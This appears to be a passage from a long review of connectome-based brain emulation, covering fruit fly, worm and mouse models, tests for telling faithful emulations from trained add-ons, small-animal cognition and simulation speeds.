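Fly modellers have better wiring data. FlyWire, a map of one female fly's brain published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons. Mineault estimates that correcting its first version took 33 person-years. The map does not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it lacks most of the circuitry that moves the legs and wings.

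#### Predicting feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues therefore chose a behaviour whose whole circuit lies inside the map. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and both the taste neurons and the motor neurons involved are in the brain. The model has identical neurons, fixed connections and one fitted number. In each experiment, the group made some of the model's neurons fire, sometimes silenced others, and counted the spikes in MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. They then did the same to living flies with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

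When the model's sugar-sensing neurons fired 10 times a second, they activated 45 neurons, and at 200 times a second they activated 455. These included all ten types that earlier experiments had linked to feeding on sugar. Activating any of the ten makes a real fly extend its proboscis, and the model reproduced this for eight of them. The model was worse at identifying neurons that feeding requires. Experiments had found five such types, but only three of them reduced the firing of the motor neuron MN9 by more than 20% when silenced in the model.

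In the largest test, the group activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types trigger the feeding response, so always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 92 of the 106, or 87%. The model missed 4 of those 14, and one of its 11 positive predictions was wrong.

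Of the 164 predictions the group could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106 from this test, the figure drops to 84% (about 49 of 58), which is still very good for a model with one fitted number.

Some of the predictions were new to biologists. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to it. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, could not block the response to strong sugar. The group tested this in living flies with two sugar solutions, one 20 times as concentrated as the other. Activating the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to the weak solution, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to the strong one.

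The model also worked for a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the grooming neuron, even though the synapse counts alone suggest that both would. Recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group has a weaker effect because it also activates three inhibitory neurons. Nobody had tested that explanation in flies when the group published.

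The model's failures mostly follow from what it omits. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting a cell that holds feeding back. In the model that cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another neuron, Usnea, matters a great deal for feeding in living flies but appeared to be neither necessary nor sufficient for it in the model. When the group suppressed a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself were silent, so Usnea probably works through these slow chemical signals, which the model leaves out.

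Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Most of the tests concern whether a neuron responds or matters for a behaviour, not exactly how much it fires.

#### Training a visual system on a task

Shiu's rule suits neurons that spike, but many cells in the fly's visual system do not. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled these cells with smoothly varying voltages. The voltage V_i of cell i follows this rule:

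T_i dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest,i + Σ_j w_ij max(0, V_j) + e_i

Here e_i is the input from light, which only the photoreceptors receive. A cell passes on a signal only when its voltage is above zero. The weight w_ij is the number of synapses from cell j to cell i, times a strength that is the same for every pair of cells of those two types. The weight is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition.

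The group assembled the wiring from maps of small parts of the visual system and repeated the pattern across 721 columns, each serving one point in the fly's field of view. The resulting model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because cells of the same type share their parameters, only 734 parameters remained unknown, compared with more than a million without the wiring map.

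To find those numbers, the group trained the network to detect motion. They showed it video clips, and a small second network used the fly network's current activity to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. The second network had no access to earlier frames, so the fly network had to do most of the computation needed to detect motion. The group used standard deep-learning methods to adjust the unknown numbers and reduce the error in the estimates. They trained 50 models this way, and the solutions varied.

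The models were trained without any recordings of neurons, so they could be tested against 26 published studies. Researchers knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to darkness. Taken together, the models predicted this correctly for all 32 types, and the best single model did so for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, are the first to detect the direction of motion, and that the cells that feed them do not detect it.

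The group then removed parts of the method and found that both the wiring and training on the task were necessary. Models with the true wiring and random values for the unknown numbers still predicted responses to light and dark but did poorly on the direction of motion. Models that were trained but had only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted activity badly.

For one type of T4 cell, the 50 models fell into three clusters. In the first, the cell preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly. In the second it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct cluster's error was only 0.4% lower than that of the cluster with the direction reversed. A network with the right wiring can therefore perform the task almost equally well by the wrong mechanism, and it took a recording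 from a real cell to rule that out with confidence.

The method also requires modellers to know what a circuit does. That is easy for motion detection, which biologists have studied for decades, but much harder for the parts of the brain that deal with memory or choice. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled only one of the visual system's many functions. They expect the approach to work best where connections are sparse. They tested it on artificial networks trained to read handwritten digits. When they knew only which cells were connected, the method predicted activity well if 10% of the possible connections existed (a median correlation of 0.85) and poorly if 80% did (0.38). When they also had estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases.

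#### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, showed a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it an upload with "91% behavior accuracy". That number appears to come from Shiu's 2024 paper, where it is the accuracy of 164 predictions from a brain model without a body. If so, it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

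Two days later the company published a more modest technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is mainly Shiu's model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulation with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software goes through four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, and food activates taste neurons on the legs and proboscis.
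2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control steering and one controls forward speed, while others start grooming. MN9 starts feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these commands into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Much of what looks lifelike comes from the last step. Eon used controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk, so the gait does not come from the connectome. Its staff also set by hand how strongly each sensation drives the brain and how far each descending neuron turns the body. They compare this to predicting much of what a car does from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. But a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and Eon uses only a few.

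Eon also connected Lappalainen's visual model to the brain, but describes that model's signals as somewhat "decorative", because they have little effect on what the fly does. The fly in the video finds its food by taste. The brain model contains neurons that respond to approaching objects and trigger escape, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, the senior scientist behind the visual model, argued that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check. Shiu largely agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

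Later research suggests that the controllers replace an important part of the animal. A connectome published in June 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that coordinate with one another, and reports that this arrangement challenges the idea of central control. If much of a fly's skill lies in those circuits, a faithful model will need them as well as the brain.

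#### The male fly and the video games

Modellers now have a map of the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues described the whole central nervous system of an adult male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports about 125 million synapses. Researchers can trace a signal's path from the eyes through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs in a single animal. They no longer have to invent a link between the brain and the muscles, as Eon did, but they still have to work out how strongly each muscle responds.

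Programmers began connecting the map to video games within days. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in Minecraft on 5 September. The Chinese WeChat account APPSO explains in *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) that events in the game provide the inputs, the software calculates the neurons' activity, and hand-designed rules help turn that activity into actions such as flying, grooming or looking for food. A software engineer at Coinbase did something similar with the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026).

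Vision is the difficult part of these projects. More than half of the neurons in the map belong to the optic lobes, where Shiu's spiking rule fails at an early stage. *Fly Rig Anatomy* compares several attempts to get around this. The Doom project supplied a constant extra current to the first relay after the eye, and a Super Mario 64 project added background activity and noise to every neuron. In both, responses further into the brain were still weak or absent.

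The hobby fly's builder instead fed the output of its motion-detection algorithm directly into the T4 and T5 cells, and the wiring from there produced sensible responses. Motion in one direction made the left-hand steering neuron fire 26 times a second and the right-hand one twice a second. An approaching object made the Giant Fiber, which triggers escape, fire 132 times a second. The builder also closed the loop by using the motion sensors of a small walking machine to drive the fly's sense of balance. This fly can't play games, but it shows what the connectome contributes better than most of the game demonstrations do.

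In several of the more striking videos, the skill comes from training. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that it had learned one song, did not work on others and made little use of what the fly "saw". Mineault found that other programmers had either trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or used deep learning to train the whole system through it. With enough training, almost any large network could do the same, so the fly's wiring hardly matters. Mineault says that getting a working loop from sensation to movement in an unaltered connectome is still a research problem.

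### The mouse

Mineault also points out that wiring accounts for more of what a brain does in flies than in mammals, where learning shapes much of the cortex. That makes a mouse brain harder to model even with a complete wiring map, and no such map exists. The largest part mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, from the MICrONS project. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers are now aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

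Modellers therefore have to generate most of the connections. They start with measurements of how often one type of cell connects to another, then use a program to generate a network with similar statistics. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described the state of the field and gave the example of a model of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the mouse's total. Such a model represents a typical piece of cortex, with none of the particular connections that a real mouse forms during its life.

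In November 2025 Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute reported a much larger simulation, of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Other groups have run simplified networks that approach the size of a human brain. These runs show that computers can handle simulations of this size, but the wiring is still a statistical guess, so they are not evidence that anyone can copy a mouse brain.

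Computing power is a small obstacle compared with the lack of data to put into the models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of the entire mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top-end graphics processor is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Four to eight of them could hold the model, although exchanging signals between processors might slow it down.

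### What all of these models leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues rated published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten features. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. They also propose a standard for a "minimal brain emulation", which a model must meet to count as an emulation, whether or not it is accurate. Its requirements include verified wiring, at least 90% of the brain's neurons, many cell types, neurons with several compartments, full plasticity and several interacting systems of chemical signals.

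The best fly models include enough neurons to pass. Shiu's model includes 91% of the neurons in the FlyWire map, and the hobby fly includes every neuron in the male map. BAAIWorm includes only 45% of the worm's neurons but models them in far more detail. No model combines that detail with a whole brain, and all of them fall short in three other ways.

None of these models learns by changing its connections through experience, as a living animal does. Lappalainen's network was trained to find unknown values, and its connections were fixed afterwards. The game-playing flies improved because programmers trained them, without using a fly's own rules for learning. Real worms learn to avoid smells they have met together with something harmful. Zebrafish larvae can learn to stay away from a place where they received shocks, and from about five days old they stop reacting to stimuli that repeat without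 consequence.

**Neuromodulators** include dopamine and the neuropeptides described earlier. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them. Some act within seconds, so they are not always a slow background influence. Hunger changes how a fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, but Shiu's model doesn't include hunger, so a simulated meal would not reduce the simulated fly's response to sugar. Eon says its simulated fly also largely lacks other states that change a real fly's behaviour, including arousal, mating and egg-laying.

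**The state of one individual.** BAAIWorm combines measurements from many worms. Eon's fly has the brain of one female, a visual system that Lappalainen's group assembled from separate maps, and a body modelled on another fly. Mixing animals can matter, since the MRC laboratory reports that 12% of neurons in the male fly's brain are wired differently from the female's. Shiu's model uses the wiring of a single fly, but every run starts with all the cells at rest. Nobody recorded what that fly's neurons were doing before it died, or tested what it had learned. The ZAPBench larva will come closer to capturing one individual's state, because researchers recorded its brain before they scanned it. But the recording was too slow to show individual spikes, and the scan will have missed most of the brain's chemistry.

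## How to tell a faithful emulation from a model that only behaves plausibly

Engineers can make a simulated fly walk like a real one without simulating any fly neurons. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies along complex paths, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained on data from real flies. If a model contains both a connectome and a trained network, you can't tell from its behaviour alone which of the two is responsible.

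### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd model to make this point. In *The digital sphinx*, posted soon after Eon released its fly video in March 2026, they connected the worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly's body. Sensory signals from the body go into the worm's 302 neurons, whose parameters stay fixed. A second network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.

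The team trained only this second network, using deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out movements, scores higher the more closely they match a real fly's, and adjusts the network to raise the score. After training, the fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and their wiring can't have evolved to coordinate six of them.

Brunton's team concluded that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, because all the learning took place in the trained part. Engineers call this reservoir computing, in which a fixed network turns its inputs into many different signals and a trained output stage combines them usefully. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide enough variety to move a fly's legs reasonably.

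The team had not tried a random network, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to. Another reviewer doubted that the result was meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the training might have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and used it to drive the legs. The reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at tasks that need more than rhythm, such as navigating by sight or keeping track of a heading.

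The game-playing flies that Mineault examined have the same weakness. If programmers trained the system to play, a good score is evidence that the training worked, and it would be evidence about the fly only if the same training failed with different wiring.

### Why many models fit one wiring map

Even without a trained add-on, a modeller has to supply many numbers that a wiring map lacks, such as the strength and delay of each synapse. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) describe realistic spiking network models as necessarily underconstrained, even when they include the best available connection data.

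Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose that neuron A receives a steady input u and excites neuron B, which sends a connection back to A. If a is the strength of the connection from A to B, and b the strength of the connection back, their activities settle at:

r_A = u + b × r_B  and  r_B = a × r_A

Substituting the first equation into the second gives r_B = a × u / (1 − ab). Now suppose that an experimenter records only B and finds that its activity is always twice the input. Any pair of strengths with a = 2 / (1 + 2b) produces this result. Here are three such pairs, with an input of 1:

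| Feedback from B to A | a | b | Activity of B | Activity of A | Activity of B with the feedback cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Inhibitory | 4 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

All three versions have the same two connections, so they look the same on a wiring map. Knowing B's neurotransmitter might rule out the inhibitory version, but it would leave the other two, which differ in speed. If each cell has a time constant of 20 ms, B approaches its final activity with a time constant of about 68 ms under moderate feedback and 149 ms under strong feedback. A recording at one frame a second would be too slow to show the difference.

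An experiment can distinguish between models only if they predict different results for it. Recording A as well or cutting the feedback would distinguish the three versions. Silencing A would not, because B would then fall silent in all of them.

*Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) deals with the same problem in larger networks by finding all the sets of synaptic strengths that could produce given responses. The responses fix some combinations of strengths exactly and only limit others. For example, a silent neuron's input must have been below its threshold, but could have been any amount below. Even so, the results suggest that in networks of realistic size, many individual synapses would be "certain", meaning that no network without them could produce the responses.

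Many different settings can work, but a small error in any one of them can still cause large errors in the model's behaviour. In the strong-feedback version, raising both a and b by 1% raises B's activity by 7.5%. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a similar effect in models of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. When the researchers changed all the connection strengths in 16 trained networks by 1%, the median error rose from 3.0° to as much as 21.1°. Modellers are unlikely to measure real synapses that precisely, so they will need to find out how living circuits keep their connection strengths properly adjusted.

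### Measuring how signals spread in the worm

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the worm measurements mentioned earlier, in which signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. The researchers bred worms whose neurons respond to light and held them still but awake. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser, for half a second or less, and recorded calcium activity in the rest of the head. Combined data from 113 worms covered about two thirds of all possible pairs of neurons in the head. Only 1,310 of the pairs they tested, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs joined by a synapse showed no response.

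A signal can take indirect routes through other cells, so the number of synapses between two neurons is not a fair prediction of how one affects the other. The team therefore used the connectome to simulate the whole network and stimulated the same neurons in the simulation. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in real worms. Across all pairs, though, the predicted response sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

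The team then let a program choose the best strength and sign for each wired connection, without adding new connections. The match improved but was still poor. This is the more worrying result for emulation because it suggests that the model had problems beyond wrong strengths and signs.

To find out how much signalling outside the synapses contributed, the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other slow-acting chemicals. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. Fifty-three pairs of neurons seemed to communicate entirely outside synapses, since one neuron responded reliably to the other in ordinary worms but did not respond in the mutants.

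These results may overstate the difficulty for other animals. The modified worms moved at less than a fifth of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may have been atypical. The simulation's timing assumptions could also be wrong. Randi and colleagues suggest that chemicals drifting between cells may be less effective over the longer distances in a mammal's brain.

Some modellers have begun to use the atlas as a demanding test of their simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of some of the worm's movement circuits. The modellers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with the atlas.

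### How many neurons must researchers record?

Recording every neuron in a mouse brain isn't feasible, so it matters whether a sample would be enough. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) argues that it could be, because the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, roughly the number of different activity patterns the task could produce. If 10 neurons were enough for a task with a complexity of 100, then 20 would be enough for one with a complexity of 10,000. Recordings from the motor cortex fitted the theory.

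But the theory is about recovering the overall course of a brain region's activity, which is much easier than recovering the mechanism. In the two-neuron example, recording B captures the output perfectly but doesn't reveal the connection strengths.

Arani (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, tried to use recordings of some units to reconstruct an artificial network that had learned to read handwritten digits. This worked when the recordings covered enough units at once, though far fewer than all of them. Many separate recordings of small random groups also worked surprisingly well, an encouraging result for projects that combine data from many animals. Even so, Arani concluded that experimenters would have to record many more neurons than they did at the time. A real brain is also harder to reconstruct because nobody knows the exact rules its cells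 follow.

How many neurons researchers need to record depends partly on how varied the brain's activity is. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that activity varies in about 30 independent ways in the worm, hundreds in the zebrafish and somewhere between 10,000 and 1 million in the mouse. The mouse figure is an extrapolation, and in all three animals the estimate grew as researchers included more neurons. So there is no agreed number of neurons that would be enough to record, and a good fit to a small recording is weak evidence that a model works like the brain.

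### Tests that would count

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as the prediction of neural activity.

The simplest test is to run the model in conditions that were not used to build it. The Beat Saber fly failed an easy version of this test when it could not play a second song. A harder version would be to remove a leg from a fly model tuned on normal walking, then compare its new gait and neural activity with those of a real fly that had lost the same leg. The modellers would have to fix every parameter beforehand so that they could not adjust the model until it gave the right answer.

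Silencing or activating chosen cells is more informative than comparing behavior alone, because a model that produces the right behavior through the wrong mechanism will usually respond wrongly when part of that mechanism is blocked. Shiu's test of 106 types of neuron in living flies is the best example so far. The most useful cells to test are those for which rival models predict different effects.

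#### Shuffled wiring

Researchers can test whether a model depends on the animal's real wiring by scrambling the connections and seeing what changes. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for the circuits that move a fly's legs. The researchers built models from two separate connectomes, each with about 10,000 neurons, without training them, and adjusted only three numbers that applied to the whole network. They then made 30 scrambled versions of each model, some of which kept much of the original structure, and adjusted the same three numbers for each version.

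Scrambled networks were often at least as rhythmic as the real one, in 9 of 30 cases for one connectome and 14 of 30 for the other. But walking also requires the muscles that bend a joint to alternate with those that straighten it. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best scrambled networks scored 0.14 and 0.08. Swapping inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons eliminated the alternation, while swapping them within a group left most of it intact.

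This supports the reviewer who suspected that the digital sphinx had an easy task. Unaided coordination between opposing muscles is good evidence for a connectome model, but a walking rhythm is not, because so many networks produce one.

Trained networks can also keep track of a heading with the wrong wiring, although this looks like a harder task. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* describes a pilot experiment in which researchers moved 70% of the connections and then trained each neuron's sensitivity. Over short periods, the scrambled networks held a heading as well as those with real wiring, so researchers could not have told them apart by heading alone. But internal activity formed a ring, as it does in the fly, only in the networks with real wiring.

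Real wiring sometimes improves performance. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller based on the wiring of a whole fly brain to walk and turn. On the sharpest turns, its average error was 8.29°, compared with 13.55° for a scrambled network that preserved each neuron's number of connections. But the controller treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that made Shiu's model lose its response to bitter tastes. It steers well even though it probably treats many inhibitory connections as excitatory, so good performance doesn't establish that it works like a fly's brain.

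The result of a shuffling test depends heavily on how researchers do the shuffling. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, let simulated flies evolve to find food. Flies with scrambled wiring did better than those with real wiring. Standard scrambling had sent about 10.6% of the output from the smell sensors directly to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real brain. This gave the scrambled flies a useful shortcut. When Park scrambled only the wiring in between, the average advantage nearly vanished.

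In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found the opposite kind of error in tests of the fly visual model. The real wiring seemed to learn faster than random wiring, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the real wiring. When the starting settings didn't favor the real wiring, the advantage disappeared. This doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant, because Dhiman compared the networks after only 5 or 10 training steps, and the stricter scrambling moved at most about a third of the connections.

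#### Learning over days

A faithful emulation should also change with experience as the animal does. Zanichelli and colleagues include this in their rating scale, which runs from models that can't learn to models that learn over seconds, days and finally years. Researchers could give real flies and emulated ones the same series of odours and shocks, then compare how quickly they learn, what else they start to avoid, and how much they remember several days later. The pattern of mistakes and forgetting would reveal more than the final score, because engineers can train almost any network to avoid an odour.

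According to Gizmodo (2026), the creator of the Doom project set the software to stimulate two of the fly's dopamine cells whenever the player takes damage. This is closer to how a fly learns than adjusting the whole network to raise a score. But to learn as a fly does, the model's synapses must also respond to that signal as a fly's do, and better play would not show whether they do.

### Why this matters for risk

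Suppose a company announces a capable system and calls it an emulated mouse. If the emulation is faithful, what biologists know about mice is a reasonable guide to what it will seek and fear, and what it can't learn. If trained components supply most of its abilities, that knowledge may be useless. Nobody could have predicted from studying worms how the digital sphinx moves. Its limits depend largely on the trained network, which engineers could enlarge without changing any worm neurons. The same problem would arise in a human emulation if its developers filled the gaps with machine learning.

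Safety assessors could replace the animal's wiring with a carefully scrambled version, retrain the system and see which abilities survive. They should treat any surviving ability as they would in any other AI system, regardless of which animal the company says it has emulated. If an ability disappears, the wiring probably contributes to it, but the assessors would still need the other tests before assuming that the system has a mouse's temperament or limits.

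## Whether an emulated small animal could be generally intelligent as it stands

Suppose that a laboratory has a faithful emulation of a small animal and does nothing to improve the brain. The argument that it could still be generally intelligent has three premises:

1. A faithful emulation has all the animal's abilities.
2. Engineers can run software faster than a brain and copy it as often as they like.
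3. With enough speed or enough copies, those abilities amount to general intelligence.

The first premise is true almost by definition if the emulation reaches level 4 of the 2008 scale, and so behaves and learns as its species does. Such an emulation would also have the animal's limits, so whether it could be generally intelligent depends largely on what small animals can do.

### What small brains can do

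Bees, with about a million neurons, learn from each other. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, 2023) gave bumblebee colonies a box of sugar water that could be opened in two ways. They trained one bee to open it one way, and that method spread through its colony. Other bees kept using it even after discovering the alternative. In colonies without a trained bee, some bees learned to open the box by themselves, but they were less proficient than bees that had learned from a trained one.

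Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, then built a box that was harder to open. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach the sugar. Three colonies had access to the boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, and the bees generally probed the boxes less as the days passed.

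Each demonstrator bee took about two days to train and would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours in total, and five of them learned to open the box without receiving a reward for the first step. So a bee can learn from another bee something it probably couldn't discover alone, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. The sample is small, though, and only two of the five later opened ten or more boxes in solo sessions.

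Honeybees can learn an abstract rule. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes an experiment where a bee sees a sample, such as a coloured disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze. One arm shows the same colour and the other a different one, and only the matching arm leads to sugar. The sample changes, so the bee can't succeed by always choosing one colour. Bees trained on colours then applied the rule to striped patterns they had never seen. According to *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, honeybees also carried the rule over from one sense to another, which nobody had shown in non-human primates. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees that saw three blue dots chose a picture of three yellow lemons over one showing a different number of items.

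These results are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* describes a small network, modelled on the insect brain, that also learns sameness and difference. An animal can therefore have one abstract ability without the others that usually accompany it in people.

Rats can learn the layout of a place before they have any use for it. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding food. On the eleventh day the researchers put food at the end, and by the next day these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. The rats seem to have built an internal model of the maze. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, note a renewed debate over whether non-human mammals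 and birds use such models, but see no serious challenge to the idea that they do.

Crows and their relatives have a wider range of abilities. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a comparison of ravens with great apes on primate tests adapted for birds. Young ravens performed much like adult apes on tasks involving quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others.

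In all these experiments, researchers fitted the task to the species. This is a fair way to test animals, and earlier researchers often underrated them because they didn't do it. But it also means that people solved part of each problem by putting it into a form the animal could handle. A general intelligence has to cope with tasks that nobody has adapted for it, including many that depend on written instructions or on reasoning about things it has never seen.

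### Why neuron counts are a poor guide

The evidence doesn't support a threshold number of neurons at which general intelligence begins, so laboratories can't rely on stopping short of one. *Bird brains* reports counts by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that songbird and parrot brains have about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion in its cortex, although its whole brain weighs six times as much as the raven's.

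It also matters where the neurons are. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares the number of neurons in the pallium with the number in the cerebellum, which is best known for its role in coordinating movement. The last column below applies these ratios to a brain that has 2 billion neurons in the two regions together:

| Group | Pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron | Share in the pallium | Pallial neurons out of 2 billion |
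|---|---|---|---|
| Parrots | 1.6 | 62% | 1.23 billion |
| Songbirds | 0.98 | 49% | 0.99 billion |
| Other birds | 0.7 | 41% | 0.82 billion |
| Mammals | 0.26 | 21% | 0.41 billion |

A parrot could therefore have three times as many pallial neurons as a mammal with the same total number of neurons. Comparisons between more distant groups are harder still. Caspar and colleagues cite small-brained fish that match large-brained animals, including primates, on various tasks. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* describes how tool use has evolved in brains with quite different structures.

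Neuron counts predict ability somewhat better within a group, because its members have brains built on a similar plan. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey of birds in which species with more pallial neurons tended to be more innovative. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reports that absolute brain size is strongly related to self-control and to a combined score on several cognitive tests. In primates, according to *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, absolute brain size predicts ability better than brain size adjusted for body size. But body size alone did better still in the same data, which the article describes as neither accurate nor comprehensive. Neuron numbers also rise with body size in birds and mammals, so part of the pattern may have little to do with intelligence.

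A neuron count therefore helps somewhat in judging whether a macaque emulation would be more capable than a marmoset emulation, but not in judging how close either is to general intelligence.

### How fast, and how many

For the second premise, speeding up an emulation is harder than copying it, because a simulation has to compute its time steps in order. Models like the fly's advance in steps of 0.1 ms, or 100 microseconds (µs). To run at N times real time, the computer must finish each step in 100/N µs. That is 50 µs per step at twice real time and 0.1 µs at a thousand times.

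Several groups have measured this for the fly. *Fly Rig Anatomy* gives times for an ordinary processor and a consumer graphics card. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted the same 166,700 neurons onto a single FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the slightly smaller model of the female brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips, which are designed for spiking networks.

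| Hardware | Activity | Time per step (µs) | Speed (multiple of real time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | camera input | about 425 | 0.23 |
| One graphics card | camera input | about 70 | 1.46 |
| One FPGA | pictures of digits | 87 | 1.15 |
| One FPGA | all-white picture | 108 | 0.92 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | taste of sugar | 5.4 | 18.6 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | every neuron firing 0.5 times a second | 18.9 | 5.3 |
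| 12 Loihi 2 chips | every neuron firing 40 times a second | 579 | 0.17 |

The speed depends heavily on how active the brain is. In the sugar test, only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. Wang and colleagues also tried steps of 1 ms, which raised the speed of the sugar test to about 80 times real time, but they had to round the delay between neurons from 1.8 ms to 2 ms.

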